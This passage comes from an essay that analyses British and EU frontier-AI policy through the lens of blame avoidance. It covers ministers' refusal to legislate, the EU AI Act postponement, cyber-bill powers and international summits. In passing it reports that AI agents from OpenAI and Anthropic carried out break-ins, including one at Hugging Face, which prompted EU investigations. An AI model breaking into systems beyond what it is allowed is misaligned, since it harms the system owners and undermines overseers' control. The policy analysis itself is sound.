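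Reynolds also left the decision to governments that had little intention of taking it. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. If Britain will act only with the United States, a US refusal means that neither country will act.

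If Reynolds worried only about Britain acting alone, he could support a conditional law. Parliament often passes acts that take effect only when a minister brings them into force. It could pass a testing requirement now, for a minister to bring into force once, say, the European Union and two other large markets had matching rules. Britain would lose no access in the meantime, and other governments could see that it was serious. A minister who rejected even this would have to give another objection to the requirement.

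**He may have been describing a real constraint.** British companies do not build general-purpose models that compete with the best American and Chinese ones. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that fast access to those models matters for Britain's economy and its cyber defences, because defenders need to find flaws as quickly as attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared model releases in Europe with those in the United States and found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union.

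These figures support Reynolds only weakly. The EU has a binding law on frontier models and Britain does not, so the difference between them, about four more delayed or missing releases in every hundred, is a rough estimate of the effect of copying that law. Even that is probably too high, since the EU's stricter competition rules for large technology companies have also held back some AI products. But a simple count gives a chatbot feature that arrives a month late the same weight as a model that never arrives. We can also learn little from it about how companies would respond to compulsory testing, which could delay the launch of every important model.

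The United States government can cut off access too. When it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, British users lost access to one that was already on sale, and Ritchie complains that the British government had no say or recourse. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so not having one does not guarantee access.

Reynolds's argument is strongest on the AI Security Institute, which can test models before release only because companies let it. Officials fear that a new regulator would end the institute's early access to American models, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. The fear predates Reynolds's interview. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the American government to keep that access. Without it, ministers would have less warning of the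 dangers they were trying to regulate.

Ritchie takes this objection seriously but thinks the government can answer it by separating the regulator from the institute and strictly limiting what they share. He points out that companies already trust the institute not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators. He also worries about relying on companies' goodwill. Companies currently get a useful free service from the institute, but a company that learns of a serious risk from the institute's testers and releases the model anyway could face negligence claims, so some companies may prefer not to learn about the risks as models become more dangerous.

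So Britain does face a constraint, but it is a better argument for designing a law carefully than for having none. The broken manifesto promise is the best evidence of blame avoidance. The main evidence against it is that Reynolds rejected a popular policy on national television. A minister who feared only the voters would have promised a bill and blamed the parliamentary timetable when it was late. Ritchie cites a 2026 poll in which 85 percent of the British public wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, as did 79 percent of the respondents most hopeful about AI.

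He may have feared blame from a different source. If Britain passed the law and a company then withdrew its newest model, businesses would complain within days and name the minister responsible. The company and the American government would share the blame if a model caused a disaster without a British law in place. The governor faced the same problem with the farmers. Fear of blame would lead to the same conduct as a sincere worry about access, so only private papers could show which motivated him.

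### The replies, and powers in another bill

The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. By this reasoning, Britain has a decision to make even though it cannot control development abroad, much as a country that builds no aircraft can decide which ones may land there.

Other parties had already found grounds for criticism. After the June restrictions, Danny Kruger of Reform UK said the episode showed that Britain was "irrelevant to the big decisions about AI" (quoted by Ritchie). In September, members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported the response that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology. A company's threat to withdraw a model would then matter less.

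Meanwhile, the government sought some powers of its own. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Industry consultation and detailed regulations were to follow.

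Smith thinks the amendment goes much further. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left roughly one day for real scrutiny.

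If Smith is right about the clause, it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's statement, because a government that believed no single country could require testing would not ask for the power to do so. The two are compatible if ministers want a power they can use against a particular supplier but oppose a standing duty on every developer, since companies might resent that duty more. In August Narayan had told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it became the right tool, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, so the government had never ruled it out in principle.

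Weaver expected officeholders who want to avoid blame to give up discretion, so asking for it is unusual. The consultation could still be a way to delay, since the powers will do little until ministers write the regulations. But operators of power stations and water systems would have to follow the rules, which is an obvious practical reason to consult them first. The rushed timetable looks more like agenda limitation used to get something done, as Reagan's supporters used it in 1981.

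Ministers had also taken steps that needed no new law. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 government departments, and that officials were planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. A new taskforce under the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, advised those firms to consider automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks.

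These measures are the equivalent of flood walls. They protect Britain against some attacks, whoever builds the models, and impose few losses on anyone likely to complain. They therefore appeal both to a government that wants to reduce risk cheaply and to one that wants to be able to say it acted.

### Does Britain have anyone to pass the buck to?

Weaver expected buck-passing to be hard in parliamentary systems, but he was comparing branches of government within one country. When a danger comes from abroad, the prime minister can pass responsibility to other governments. Britain's conduct on AI therefore suggests one exception to his prediction.

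It is a limited exception. Responsibility is hard to pass to foreign governments because they have not agreed to take the decision and are not accountable to British voters. After a disaster, any opponent could quote the manifesto and point to Labour's majority in the Commons. Byrne's reply shows how easily people, even members of the governing party like him, can return the question to Parliament.

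The absence of a government AI bill in Britain fits agenda limitation better than buck-passing. A British cabinet can usually keep a subject from a vote just by not introducing a bill. In Washington, Senator Cruz had to stand up and object to stop a vote on AI safety. No British minister had to do anything comparable between 2024 and 2026. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes introduced his own AI regulation bill in the House of Lords, but bills from individual peers seldom become law without the government's help.

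Burnham also published the institute's letter and described a tipping point, which a government trying to keep AI off the agenda would avoid. Doing so made it harder for him to claim later that nobody had warned him. He may have intended to build support for action, or he may have wanted to look like a worried observer of a problem that other governments must solve. A commitment to legislate would have made the first explanation more likely, but his business secretary rejected one six days later.

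His remark about the benefits hack has similarly mixed effects. Blaming AI tools takes some attention away from the department whose defences failed, but it makes the danger sound present rather than hypothetical, which increases the pressure on him to respond.

### What the European Union postponed

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed part of it in 2026. One set of duties in the Act applies to "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and another applies to developers of general-purpose models, including frontier ones, whatever their customers use them for. People who cite the postponement as a retreat from frontier AI safety often confuse the two sets.

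| Duties | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties on those developers | 2 August 2026 | No change |

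The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the postponement in November 2025. Its main reason was that the bodies writing the European technical standards for the act had missed their deadline. The act's requirements are general, for example that a system must be accurate and that people must be able to oversee it, and companies needed the detailed standards because following them is a way to show compliance. Several member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of digital regulation.

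The European Commission proposed starting the duties soon after the standards were ready, with the dates in the table as final limits. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which make any further postponement visible. An officeholder who wanted to avoid blame would usually choose the flexible version, because nobody can miss a deadline that depends on someone else's work.

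The standards were missing, so the official reason for the delay is credible. But it is incomplete, because the act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late. Writing them would have taken time and staff, and companies might have objected to the result. Postponing pleased the companies immediately, and most of the people who lost protection will never know. A job applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 is unlikely to find out why, and so is unlikely to blame a commissioner.

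Lobbying also helps explain the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on time that August, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. If it had mainly feared American technology companies and their government, it would more likely have delayed the rules on frontier AI and kept the high-risk rules on schedule.

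### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. British ministers have declined to create these duties.

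Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, after the summer's break-ins by their AI agents.

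The Commission could plausibly have said that the act did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, which, according to Parekh, left the incident in a grey zone. Formal investigations would risk a defeat in court and a quarrel with Washington, so if they go ahead, they will be strong evidence against a general pattern of blame avoidance.

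The investigations could also turn out to be symbolic, since a regulator can earn praise for opening a case and let judges take the blame if it fails. If the Commission loses because of the exemption and then asks lawmakers to narrow it, the Commission probably wanted the power. If it says the exemption settles the matter, it will look more as if it was relieved to lack jurisdiction.

Limited staff may hold the EU back, whatever its motives. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, while Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists. However, the EU has the power to make companies cooperate, which Britain lacks.

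European officials share Reynolds's worry about acting alone. On 4 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met senior officials near Brussels to prepare her annual speech, and AI dominated the discussion. Parekh writes that commissioners have since been asking whether tougher rules would damage Europe's economy if no other government followed, and that they had reached no conclusion by late September. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned the year before that Europe might have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate, and Reynolds said almost the same thing in his interview. But the EU had already passed its law, at a time when most leading developers were American.

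This also weakens the claim that Britain would be acting alone. Companies that sell frontier models in the EU already have to meet EU requirements, so a British law with the same requirements would add little work. It would add a second regulator, whose orders might conflict with the EU's, but a treaty or a promise to accept European test results could deal with much of that.

National politicians in the EU can shift blame more easily than British ministers can. The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so a German or Spanish minister can say that frontier AI is a matter for Brussels. Newspapers might well accept this, as they did when the European Central Bank took the lead on bailouts. There was also a good practical reason for the arrangement, since the twenty-seven member states would have struggled to hire separate teams of specialists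 to examine the same few models.

### Summits and expert panels

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A few days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

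The summit could be seen as a delaying tactic, since Sunak attracted worldwide attention for taking the danger seriously without having to impose anything on anyone. It does not fit the definition of buck-passing well, though, because a summit has no authority to decide, and the governments that attend still have to pass any law themselves.

Bletchley also had practical results. Britain launched its testing institute there, and the institute's findings now make inaction harder to defend. The participants commissioned the international expert report that first appeared in full in January 2025. In Seoul, six months after Bletchley, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models and publish plans for managing them. Ritchie thinks a British law could take most of its content from those promises and would only have to make them enforceable.

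Later summits did less about safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts emphasised investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. According to Parekh's summary, the *New York Times* concluded from more than twenty interviews that such meetings are quickly forgotten and that many countries are waiting for the United States and China to take the lead.

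Weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little of governments beyond research and cooperation, but two years later many of them signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on the chemicals that damage ozone. The protocol succeeded partly because the United States wanted the limits and the largest American producer of the chemicals came to support them. Neither condition is assured for AI. Some American companies have called for regulation, but their government has rejected international control.

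Expert panels differ mainly in their powers. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies. The United Nations created a scientific panel in 2025 on similar terms. Because new editions of such reports keep appearing, a minister can put off a decision indefinitely by waiting for the next one. The EU's panel of 60 scientists, by contrast, can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then use its legal powers. An alert would put pressure on the Commission to act, so a Commission intent on avoiding blame would be unwise to give the panel that role. But officials appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, about two months before enforcement began, though the delay may have had ordinary bureaucratic causes.

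Burnham has made AI a central subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He wants a global code on AI, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its core principle: humans must always keep control of AI systems. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) connects the plan to the 2027 summit in Manchester. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) describes 2027 as a very important year for AI regulation.

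The G20 normally decides by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. If Britain will not legislate until they agree, any one of them can block British legislation. That condition would suit a government that wanted to do nothing. But the timing does not fit a delay meant to help at an election, because Britain need not hold a general election until the summer of 2029. If the summit fails, Burnham will have to explain the failure to voters well before then, and as host he will attract much of the attention.

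Technical preparations are better evidence of what Britain intends. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the AI Security Institute would help shape common technical standards and would publish its first ideas that afternoon. He told Parliament the same day that Britain would explore using its expertise in computer hardware to verify what companies say about their AI systems. Governments will need such tools to check that others are keeping an agreement. A government that wanted only publicity from a meeting of leaders in Manchester would have no use for them, though a promise to "explore" verification commits Britain to very little.

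In the same speech, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". If legislation is ready for Parliament when the Manchester summit ends, that would suggest the talks were groundwork for it. If the summit fails and ministers respond by proposing another, delay would be the better explanation for the talks.

### China

There is too little public evidence to judge whether Chinese leaders avoid blame for frontier AI risks. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and since 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots with the government and assess their security before launch. But its AI rules have dealt largely with content and political stability. Nobody outside the leadership can see what officials have told their superiors about catastrophic risks, or who argued for waiting. Weaver's reasoning suggests that leaders would blame a company or local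 officials after a serious accident, but no known AI accident in China can be used to test this.
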